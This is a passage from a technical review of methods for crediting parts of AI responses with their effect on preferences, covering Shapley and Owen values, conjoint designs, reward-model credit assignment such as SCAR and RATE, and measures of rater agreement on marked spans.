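| What would the response lose if an editor deleted only this span? | Leave-one-out effect | a 0, b 0, c 2 |
| How much of the total score of 8 should each span get credit for? | Shapley value | a 3.5, b 3.5, c 1 |
| Are two spans worth more or less together than separately, on average? | Shapley interaction index | a and b −7.5, a and c 1.5, b and c 1.5 |

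An editor who wants a shorter response needs the first row. Deleting b would cost nothing, although its Shapley value is 3.5.

### What Shapley values hide

Another response could have spans that don't interact. The first two would add 3.5 points each to any version, and the third would add 1. Its Shapley values would also be 3.5, 3.5 and 1, but deleting its second span would lower the score by 3.5 points. Shapley values depend on interactions, but each span gets only one number, so readers can't recover the interactions from the values.

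Averaging can also make a span look irrelevant. If raters had scored the caveat alone at −4 instead of −1, its Shapley value would be 0, even though it would still add 2 points to every version that contains an answer.

Reporting the interaction indices alongside the Shapley values helps, but the two sets of numbers can't be added together to break down the score. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley values already account for the total, so the pair terms would have to sum to zero, but here they sum to −4.5. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) found in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that this mismatch can exaggerate interactions or give them what look like the wrong signs.

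Both papers propose replacements whose single and pair terms do add up to the total. For the egg response they work out as follows:

| Method | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values plus interaction index | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 6 | 6 | −1 | −7 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Faith-Shap | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

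The Shapley-Taylor index, when it includes pairs, gives each single span its value in isolation and assigns the rest of the value to pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that this puts too much weight on the pairs. For text, another drawback is that the index relies on how people rate isolated fragments.

Faith-Shap treats Shapley values as the result of a regression. The regression gives each span a number so that adding up the numbers for the spans in a version comes as close as possible to that version's value, with an exact match for the blank and full versions. With a particular set of weights, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. In the egg example they fit badly, predicting 4.5 for the answer with its caveat when the actual rating was 8. Faith-Shap adds a number for each pair of spans and fits again. Its predictions for the six partial versions are then each off by half a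 point, because pair terms cannot capture an interaction among all three spans.

### Fragments with no sensible value

All these averages except the leave-one-out effect use v(c), the rating of "Add a minute if the egg is very large" as a complete response. That rating would be hard to interpret, because one rater might mark the sentence down as useless, another might guess the missing boiling time, and a third might assume that the page had failed to load. The caveat comes first in two of the six orders, so a third of the weight in its Shapley value goes to the rating of a text that no assistant would write.

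The researcher could leave that version out and average over only the four orders in which an answer comes before the caveat. The values are then 3, 3 and 2, which still add up to 8 and do not depend on v(c). These are no longer ordinary Shapley values, but every version used to compute them makes sense to a reader.

Another option is to group the spans. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the Owen value as a Shapley value calculated from only those orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. If a and b form a group and c stands alone, four orders remain, and the Owen values are 3.75, 3.75 and 0.5. The researcher can report that the answer is worth 7.5, split equally between its two copies, which is clearer than listing two sentences at 3.5 each without showing that they give the same answer.

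But this grouping makes the fragment problem worse, because the caveat now comes first in half the orders instead of a third. That is why its value falls from 1 to 0.5. A better way to handle dependence is to treat the first answer and its caveat as one unit that raters always see whole. This leaves four versions, all of which read normally except the blank one. The blank version is worth 0, the repetition alone is worth 6, and the unit is worth 8 with or without the repetition. The Shapley value is therefore 5 for the unit and 3 for the repetition. The drawback is that the caveat no longer has its own score.

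Researchers should choose the groups of spans before looking at the ratings, since different groupings produce different results. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings. They also note that a group can score highly either because its spans work well together or because several of them matter separately.

Grouping spans also reduces the number of versions needed. With ten spans in five pairs, Owen values require 192 versions instead of 1,024, because no version splits more than one pair. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Owen values for this reason when a reward model does the scoring.

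### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose two responses are evenly matched, and adding either of two spans to one of them raises its log-odds of winning by 1. The log-odds are the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first span raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, and the second raises it to 88%. The effects add up in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. In win rates, the second span seems to add 15 points instead of 23.

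The size and even the sign of the interaction in win rates depend on where the response starts:

| Log-odds with neither span | Win rate with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | +8 points |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | −8 points |

The same two spans appear to reinforce each other against a strong rival and to be partly redundant against an equal one. Win rates are better for finding out how many raters would change their choice, while log-odds are better for comparing results with a reward model, whose scores are on that scale. Any claim that two spans interact needs to include the scale used.

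The same curve can explain why a grave error seems to make everything else irrelevant. If the error leaves a response with log-odds of −5, a span that adds 1 raises its win rate only from 0.7% to 1.8%, even though raters may care about the span as much as ever. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, use a model of this kind for 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two language models. Their model gives each step down a ten-point accuracy scale its own penalty, so a serious error can lower a response's score far more than a slight one. It adds that penalty to the value of features such as length and tables. Because the model assumes that inaccuracy doesn't change how much a user cares about style, it can't show whether raters who spot a grave error stop paying attention to the rest.

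Some interactions remain on any scale that keeps the versions in the same order. The caveat makes a blank response worse and an answer better, and no such scale can make those two effects equal. The same is true of the repetition, which adds a lot to a blank response and nothing to one that already has the answer. If a span's effect always has the same sign and varies only in size, researchers should check whether the interaction disappears in log-odds before explaining it by the text's content.

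### Too many versions to test

Each extra span doubles the number of versions that can be made by removing spans. Ten spans give 1,024 versions, which would need 102,400 judgements at 100 per version. Testing only the full response, the 10 versions that lack one span and the 45 that lack two reduces this to 56 versions, or 5,600 judgements. That would catch an answer given in two spans, but not one given in three, because every version tested would still contain a copy.

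A program can test far more versions than a group of people can, but Kang and colleagues note that earlier interaction indices were practical only up to about 20 features because they listed every combination up to a given size. SPEX handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few combinations matter and choosing which parts to mask so that it can identify them. By the researchers' formula and settings, 1,000 features require roughly 38,000 queries, which is manageable for a model but far too many for human raters of a single response.

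*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) reduces computation by considering only interactions between neighbouring spans, on the assumption that words interact most strongly with those nearby. That assumption is reasonable for a phrase like "not good", but the method would miss the interaction between an answer in the first sentence and its repetition in the last, which is a common pattern in AI responses.

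### Random subsets

Researchers can instead show each rater a random version and use a statistical model to fill in the versions they didn't test. In the simplest design, a computer decides separately for each span whether to keep it. Raters compare the result with the rival, and the researchers fit:

log-odds of choosing the response = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if span i is present and 0 if it is not. The additive part has one coefficient for each span, and the last sum has one for each pair. With ten spans, the model has 56 coefficients, including β₀, instead of a separate value for each of the 1,024 combinations. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) uses a model of this form for survey experiments, then converts the results back into changes in the probability of a choice, which avoids confusion about the scale.

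If the computer keeps each span half the time, every judgement provides evidence about all ten spans, because some raters see a given span and others don't. To detect an interaction between two spans, researchers need about four times as many judgements as they need to detect a single span's effect of the same size, because they have to compare four groups of judgements instead of two.

The model assumes that groups of three or more spans have no interaction of their own. The egg example has such an interaction, so the fit would be slightly wrong however many raters took part. A researcher can check this assumption by setting aside some versions, predicting their results from the others and measuring the error.

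Choosing how often to keep each span is harder. If each span has a 50% chance of being kept, a typical version of a ten-span response loses half its text, and raters may judge such fragments differently from a normal response, as Murray and Gold found with partial pictures. At 90%, 35% of versions are complete and another 39% lack only one span. Versions made at this rate read much better, but only 1% of them lack both members of any given pair of spans, so they provide little evidence about redundancy.

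The choice also changes what the study measures. In the egg example, the average effects would be:

| Chance of keeping each span | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.97 |

The first row shows Banzhaf values, which weight every combination of the other spans equally. The values in the second row are close to the leave-one-out effects because most versions contain nearly all the spans. Two research teams could study the same response with the same raters and disagree about whether the answer or the caveat matters more, only because one team deleted more text.

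### What conjoint analysis adds

Survey researchers have long used this kind of design. In conjoint analysis, which market researchers introduced in the early 1970s, people choose between products, candidates or other options whose features vary. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains how to estimate causal effects by fully randomizing those features.

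In one of their experiments, 311 people compared imaginary candidates for US president. Each candidate had eight attributes, such as age, religion and military service, and a computer chose the value of each at random. Participants rated only 3,466 of the 186,624 possible candidates, but the researchers could still estimate the effect of each attribute by averaging over the others.

They call this average the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a span, it is the share of raters who choose the response when the span is present minus the share when it is absent, averaged over the random versions of everything else, including the rival response if that varies. They also define an interaction effect, the difference in one attribute's AMCE between two values of another attribute. In the egg example, if the computer kept each span half the time, the AMCE of b would be 0 rating points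 in versions with a and 7.5 in versions without it, so the interaction would be −7.5.

The method assumes that a participant's choice doesn't depend on the options they saw in other rounds, that the position of the options doesn't affect the choice, and that the features are assigned at random. Researchers control the random assignment. The first assumption is doubtful if one rater sees several versions of the same response, because the rater may remember what is missing. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest comparing results from the first round with those from later rounds, or using only the first round. Showing the two responses in random order balances out any effect of position, and Fradkin and colleagues also include a term for the right-hand position in their model.

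The AMCE does not require the spans to act independently. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain that when the features are independently random, an ordinary linear regression gives the correct average effect even if the features interact. But the AMCE is still an average, and *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that a value close to zero doesn't mean that a feature has no influence. For example, "Enjoy your breakfast!" might appeal to raters after a recipe and put them off after a warning about food poisoning. If both versions were equally common, the two effects could cancel out.

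Because the average depends on which combinations appear, Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making all of them equally likely unless there is a good reason not to, and stating the choice clearly. With spans there often is a good reason, since keeping half the text produces many odd fragments. They also excluded combinations that made no sense, such as a doctor with less than two years of college in an experiment on immigration. The equivalent for text is to show the caveat only with an answer. The caveat's effect is then 2 in every version that allows a comparison, and v(c) is not needed. The spans are no longer independent under this rule, so the analysis has to compare versions with and without the caveat only among those that contain an answer.

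Conjoint studies tend to be large. In a literature review that Molitor and colleagues cite, the middle half of studies had between 3,000 and 11,000 choices, counting every round each participant completed, and the middle half of effects were between about 2 and 12 percentage points. Researchers may keep checking the results and stop as soon as one looks significant. When Molitor and colleagues simulated this with no real effects, ordinary tests had produced a false positive in about 35% of runs by 2,500 participants. Their alternative tests allow for repeated checking and kept the rate below 5%. With real effects of moderate size, these tests often let a study stop early, and the average reduction in sample size was frequently more than a quarter of the planned sample.

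An imaginary candidate always has some age and some religion, so changing an attribute never leaves the description incomplete. A random-subset design would have the same advantage if it rewrote spans instead of deleting them. If the computer chose between "Boil it for six minutes" and "Boil it until it is done", the caveat would always come after an instruction.

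## Estimating span effects without asking raters again

People can judge only a few of a response's partial versions, but a reward model can score all of them, so its scores can stand in for v(S). Researchers have mostly used these scores to speed up training, so their experiments usually measure how good the trained model becomes and rarely check whether the credited spans are the ones that influenced a person's preference.

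### Shapley values from a reward model

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the reward model's single final score among the parts of the response:

1. A program splits the response into units. In very short responses each token is a unit. In medium-length ones the units are constituents, meaning grammatical groups such as noun phrases, which a parser identifies. In long ones they are sentences.
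2. The program keeps some units in their original positions, puts blank space where the others were, and has the reward model score the result. That score is v(S). A completely blank response counts as 0.
3. It estimates each unit's Shapley value through Owen values, so the number of versions grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each one.
4. Each unit's value becomes a reward at that unit's last token.

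The total reward at token t is:

R(t) = drift penalty(t) + α × Shapley reward(t) + (1 − α) × r, with the last term only at the final token

Here r is the score of the full response, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of r spread across the spans. In the earlier example, the answer, its repetition and the caveat had Shapley values of 3.5, 3.5 and 1. With α = 0.8, they receive 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8, and the remaining 1.6 is added at the end of the response, which keeps the total at 8.

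Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with a single final reward, an even split across all tokens, and an older attention-based method. They set α at 0.8 for film reviews and helpful answers and at 1 for summaries. The table gives average scores on test prompts.

| Task | Model in training | Single final reward | Even split | SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
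| Summarizing Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Giving helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the same kind of reward that SCAR was maximizing, so they show that SCAR maximizes that reward well. Comparisons judged by language models, with no people involved, provide more independent evidence. The models chose SCAR's summaries over those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its helpful answers 56.3% of the time.

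Computing time depends heavily on the size of the units. On the summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours on one graphics processor with tokens as units, but only 7 hours with constituents. Performance was similar, although Cao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each.

### What the policy-invariance theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove that a language model that is optimal under SCAR's rewards is also optimal under the original single reward, and vice versa. The proof is short. Shapley values add up to the score of the full response, so every complete response earns the same total whatever α is. Two reward schemes that give every response the same total must also agree on which model is best. (Later rewards have to count as much as earlier ones, which is the usual setting for text.)

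An even or random split of the score would also add up to the full score, so the theorem doesn't show that SCAR credits the right spans. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats crediting the right spans as a separate requirement, arguing that the credit for an action should reflect its causal effect on the total reward.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum. If training always did, the methods in the table would have ended up about equal. SCAR also doesn't correct faults in the reward model, because it leaves the optimum unchanged. If the reward model overvalues friendly closings, for example, SCAR may help the language model learn to write them sooner.

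The values are also hard to read as likes and dislikes, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary but SCAR fixes the blank response at 0. Suppose a developer subtracts 6 from every score in the three-span example. No predicted choice changes, but each Shapley value falls by 2, a third of the shift, leaving 1.5, 1.5 and −1. The caveat now seems to harm the response. Such a shift preserves the differences between spans but can change the sign of any one value.

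### Inferring part scores from whole-response choices

Other methods avoid scoring partial versions. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages the attention weights in the reward model's last layer and gives each token a share of the final score in proportion to its weight. This adds almost no computation, because the model computes the weights anyway.

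The attention method's shares all have the same sign as the final score, so a bad sentence in a good response still gets a positive reward. SCAR can give that sentence a negative reward. In Cao and colleagues' example, a film review says that some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gave "moving" a reward of 4.0 and gave negative rewards to several of the words about disturbing scenes. The attention method gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

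Attention-based credit improved training. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55, compared with 5.78 for a single final reward. But an even split reached 6.44, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward over the text instead of giving it all at the end. On film reviews, the even split did worse than the single reward, and attention did better than both. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the important words, unless the method also clearly beats an even split.

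Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, instead trained a reward model to score segments. A language model can usually predict the rest of a phrase more confidently than the start of a new one, so they began a new segment wherever its uncertainty passed a cutoff. They then defined the score of a response as the average of its segment scores:

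e(y) = (1/T) × Σ r(segment t, given the text before it)

T is the number of segments. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with e in place of the usual score, so ordinary choices between whole responses are enough. But those choices don't directly determine the segment scores, because two segments scored 3 and 1 have the same average as two scored 2 and 2. The model can learn to distinguish these cases only from similar segments that appear in many different responses.

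Even a correct segment score doesn't measure the effect of removing that segment. If a response's score is the average of its segment scores, a response with segments scoring 4, 2 and 0 scores 2. Deleting the middle segment leaves the average at 2, provided the other scores don't change, so removing a segment with a positive score can have no effect.

Yin and colleagues used the segment rewards to train Phi3-mini, a small language model, and tested it on two sets of user requests with language models as judges:

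| How training gave the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 18.89% | 25.1% |
| Once per response | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| Per sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% |
| Per token | 27.82% | 27.2% |
| Per segment | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| Per segment, from a model trained on whole responses | 14.39% | 11.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to attribution. When a reward model trained only on whole responses was used to score segments, training left the language model worse than it was before. Part of the reason may be that nothing kept the total reward fixed. The model's answers shrank to less than half their original length, as expected if each extra segment tended to reduce the total reward. SCAR avoids that failure, but it also relies on a whole-response model to score incomplete text.

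### Rewriting a response, then rewriting it back

A reward model can also score complete texts that differ in one respect. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 attributes, such as clarity and harmlessness. For each one, GPT-4o found the relevant words in a response and rewrote the text around them, making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. The researchers then checked whether the rewrite changed which response the reward model chose.

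Their method shows that two models can make the same choice for different reasons. Two reward models gave a higher score to a response that declined to share private information about a phone number than to one that tried to identify its owner. The first model's choice flipped when a rewrite made the refusal less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The second model's choice did not flip under those rewrites, but it did under the ones for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice.

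However, a language model that rewrites a text for one purpose often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RATE* by testing an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

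One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and had a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The corrected spelling raised the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two versions makes it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered it.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) adds a second rewrite that restores the attribute. GPT-4o turned the opening back into "It was great", but the typos stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so the estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, RATE's estimates stayed close to zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing the two groups of reviews drifted further below it.

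The errors cancel on average only if two assumptions hold. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter adds lists when it makes a text more helpful and removes them when it makes a text less helpful. RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness would then include the effect of the lists.

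With this correction, Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They argue that "length bias" may be mainly a product of poor measurement. But Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs with the same double rewriting, and the models they tested still favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

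RATE estimates an average effect over many responses, but the same procedure could help estimate the effect of a single span. A language model could remove "Enjoy your breakfast!" from the egg answer and then add a friendly closing back. The new closing might be "Happy cooking!", so the comparison would measure the effect of having a friendly closing, not the effect of the exact words "Enjoy your breakfast!"

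In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. To test an explanation, a language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Testing both directions catches some rewriting errors, since a rewriter that always tidies the text would tend to raise both scores. After training on this kind of test, 48.4% of the explanations passed in both directions with the most favourable combination of models, compared with 35.6% of those that GPT-4o proposed for the same reward model.

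### Features that predict choices across a dataset

Researchers can also leave the responses unchanged and look for patterns in choices people have already made. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, on the results. It learned 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference between responses, with an average of four active per pair. The researchers used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how it related to raters' choices, holding the difference in length constant.

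These few features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and many were easy to interpret. In votes from Arena, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower chance of winning, and using headings, lists and bold text with a 19-point higher chance. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower chance. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could learn to penalize it even when it is relevant.

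The main advantage of reusing existing judgements is statistical power. Detecting a 7-point difference around 50% takes about 800 judgements on each side, by the formula for removal tests, or 1,600 pairs that differ in the feature. If one pair in ten differs in it, 16,000 pairs are enough. The helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset alone has about 43,000 prompts. A removal test of one response would need 1,600 new judgements to detect an effect of that size, and would not measure the effect in other responses.

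However, the result hardly explains any one choice. A 7-point average effect could mean that the feature decides 7% of choices and has no influence on the rest, or that it pushes many choices in opposite directions. Movva and colleagues found opposing preferences among raters in Community Alignment, who generally chose bulleted lists over paragraphs, although an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Many features, such as directness, also have no particular span that someone could mark or delete.

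The features also may not cause raters' choices, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. They did not change the responses, so a feature may predict choices because it accompanies something else that raters like. As a check, the researchers compared the features with 5,000 explanations that raters had written. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the features resemble raters' stated reasons, but those reasons may not be what caused their choices.

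### The reward model's score and the rater's choice

Apart from the dataset-wide approach, these methods explain why a reward model gave a score. They explain a rater's choice only as far as the model responds to the same things as the rater. Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment suggests it often doesn't. When people and models judged the same rewritten pairs, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For reward models, the figure was about 15% when the rewrite added lists but over 50% when it added jargon or vagueness.

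The average looks worse than it is, because each human majority came from only three people. Suppose 60% of all raters would prefer one version. Three random raters would produce a majority for it 65% of the time, so a model that always picked the more popular version would disagree with their majority in 35% of cases. This sampling noise can't easily explain the results on jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

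The second part of the objection is that reward models learn from complete responses, and SCAR's blanked-out versions look nothing like them. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model can fit preferences between full responses perfectly and still give unfinished ones any score at all, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. Cao and colleagues list among SCAR's limitations its assumption that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully.

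The theorem describes what could happen, and actual models may do better. SCAR clearly outperforms an even split, which suggests that scores for fragments carry some information about the full score. That may be enough for a developer training against a particular reward model, who only needs to explain that model's score.

There are also ways to make the fragments less strange. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on the beginnings of responses, treating the beginning of a preferred response as preferred. With enough data, the reward model's score reflects how likely a response that starts that way is to win. This training covers text that stops early but not text with gaps in the middle. Cao and colleagues say that, ideally, the language model would fill the gaps many times and v(S) would be the average score of the results. *SAVOIR* (2026) similarly simulates how conversations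 would continue. Its full method improved a measure of reaching conversational goals by 7.5% over the baseline, compared with 4.2% for a version that used only the final outcome.

However, filling the gaps changes what is being measured. If researchers delete "Boil it for six minutes" and a competent model writes a boiling time back in, the deletion will seem to have almost no effect. The problem is greatest if researchers score a partial text by its best possible completion, as *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes for guiding a model while it writes. Such a score measures how good the remaining text could become, which is useful for generation but not for finding out what a rater responded to.

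Researchers would have to compare a reward model's estimates with human removal tests on the same versions to settle how well the model can replace raters. They could take ten responses with five spans each, ask 100 fresh raters to compare each full and shortened version with a fixed rival (6,000 judgements in total), and convert the results to log-odds. They would then check how closely the drops in the model's score matched the human effects, and whether the model predicted those effects better than a simple rule such as "longer spans matter more". Scoring each shortened version once with the span deleted and once with it blanked out would also show how much the blanks themselves lower the score.

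Even a perfect reward model would not match the human results exactly, because those results would be noisy. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across spans, and each estimate had a standard error of 6.5 points, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.84. No one appears to have published such a comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues' study comes closest, because people and models judged the same controlled changes, but it did not remove individual spans.

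## Measuring whether raters agree on spans

People who mark the same response usually mark different words. A developer with one rater's marks therefore needs to know whether another rater, or the same rater a week later, would have marked the same words. Agreement on marks was low in Sullivan and colleagues' film study, averaging about 0.3, and negligible in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of AI responses. But raters can differ for several reasons, some of which do not make the marks less useful.

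### Kinds of disagreement

Suppose two raters mark the egg recipe:

| They differ on | First rater | Second rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries | Marks "Add salt so the water boils faster." | Marks only "so the water boils faster" |
| Detection | Marks the sentence about salt as wrong | Doesn't notice the mistake |
| Severity | Calls the mistake serious | Calls it minor |
| Reason | Calls the sentence inaccurate | Calls it unnecessary |
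| Taste | Likes "Enjoy your breakfast!" | Finds it out of place |

Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement about where spans begin and end, and more careful reading should reduce missed mistakes. Neither should change disagreement that comes from personal preference, such as whether a rater likes being wished a good breakfast.

Raters often disagree about boundaries even when they see the same fault. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) describes a Croatian sentence in which both raters found a word-order error but marked different stretches of text. Some raters also habitually mark more text. In *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of articles about conspiracy theories, one rater consistently marked longer spans than the other, although the researchers found little disagreement about what the passages contained.

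Differences of taste are harder to identify because they can look like carelessness. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, showed six expert translators 40 pairs of translations, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional, and asked which was better. On average, two experts agreed on 62% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One expert agreed with each of the others on only 50% to 57.5% of the pairs, about what guessing would produce. But this was the only expert with a statistically significant preference for the human translations, so they may have valued different things. The evidence is weak, since six tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

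Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the rater may approve of it, have no opinion about it or have missed it. If only one rater marks the sentence about salt, the researcher can't tell whether the other disagreed or wasn't paying attention. If neither marks it, many measures count that as agreement, even if one rater believed the claim and the other never read it.

### Agreement measures on one example

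Suppose a response is 100 characters long. One rater marks characters 11 to 30 and another marks characters 21 to 50. They have marked 20 and 30 characters, with 10 in common. The F1 score compares the shared text with the total that each rater marked:

F1 = 2 × shared characters / (first rater's characters + second rater's characters) = 20 / 50 = 0.40

Raw agreement also counts the 60 characters that neither rater marked, so the raters agree on 70% of the text. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

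κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater had marked as much text as they did, but at random. Here P_e is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0 | A near miss counts as complete disagreement |
| Any overlap | 1 | One shared character is enough |
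| Character F1 | 0.40 | No correction for chance |
| Raw agreement | 70% | Unmarked text can dominate the result |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | The result depends on how much text is unmarked |
| Krippendorff's alpha, by character | 0.20 | The same as for kappa |

F1 isn't corrected for chance, so raters who mark a lot tend to score higher. If two raters mark shares p and q of a text at random, their expected F1 is about 2pq / (p + q). That is 0.24 in the example, so the actual 0.40 is better than chance. But two raters who each marked 80% of a response at random would score about 0.80.

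Kappa, on the other hand, changes when the amount of unmarked text changes. If the two raters make the same marks in responses of different lengths, the results are:

| Length of response | F1 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 characters | 0.40 | 40% | −0.15 |
| 100 characters | 0.40 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1,000 characters | 0.40 | 97% | 0.39 |

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, as in the last row. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes this as the kappa paradox. To use kappa, researchers also have to decide what counts as an unmarked item, such as a character, a word or a sentence. *BAIT* (2026), a dataset of news passages that might bias a reader, uses F1 for spans because raters can mark any stretch of text, which leaves no fixed set of unmarked items for calculating chance agreement. Its two raters had an average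 F1 of 0.50. It uses kappa only for whether an article contains a given kind of bias, and there kappa averaged 0.53.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement they observed by the disagreement expected from random marking, then subtract the result from 1. The ordinary version needs a shared list of items for raters to judge. *ClaimPT* (2026), which presents a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, explains that when only one of two raters marks a span, adding a "no annotation" label distorts the result and dropping the case hides the disagreement. In that dataset, counting only spans that both raters annotated raised F1 to 0.54. A version called unitized alpha avoids the problem by comparing marked and unmarked stretches along the whole text.

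Gamma, another measure for free spans, pairs up the two raters' marks so that they differ as little as possible in position and label, then corrects for chance. It gives partial credit for near misses, but it takes a lot of computation and is harder to interpret. In *ConspirED* it was 0.57 for spans and labels together. Common labels affect that figure much more than rare ones, so it can hide poor agreement on the rare ones. James notes that neither F1 nor gamma has a standard scale for what counts as good agreement.

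A high score on any of these measures shows that raters are consistent, but they can still be wrong. For example, most of Nisbett and Wilson's readers agreed about the effect of the passage about the baby's crib, but were probably mistaken.

### Machine translation: MQM and ESA

Translation researchers have been marking error spans for over a decade. In their best-known scheme, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a rater marks each error, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and calls the error major or minor. A formula then computes the score, typically by subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi and colleagues compared MQM with their own scheme, ESA (Error Span Annotation). ESA keeps the marks and severities but drops the categories, which makes marking faster. After marking, the rater also gives the translation an overall score from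 0 to 100.

How many errors people mark depends heavily on who they are. The MQM professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 errors per passage, while other experts had marked 3.37 in an earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations. The two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00. The earlier experts' marks overlapped with 93% of the ESA marks, but the ESA marks overlapped with only 29% of theirs. The 93% is inflated because a passage in which the ESA raters marked nothing counts as fully covered. Still, the ESA raters rarely flagged something the earlier experts had considered fine, and differed from them mostly by marking much less.

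Kocmi and colleagues compared agreement between groups, and also asked the same raters to mark the same texts again after two months:

| Agreement measure | Same rater, ESA | Same rater, MQM | Different raters, ESA | Different raters, MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Agreement on the order of scores (Kendall) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
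| Both found some error in the passage (recall) | 70% | 62% | 67% | 40% |

The paper says ESA did better on every score, but MQM had the higher Kendall correlation when the same raters repeated the task. The setup also favoured ESA in the comparison between different raters, because the two ESA groups used the same interface, while the two MQM groups used different interfaces and saw the documents in different orders.

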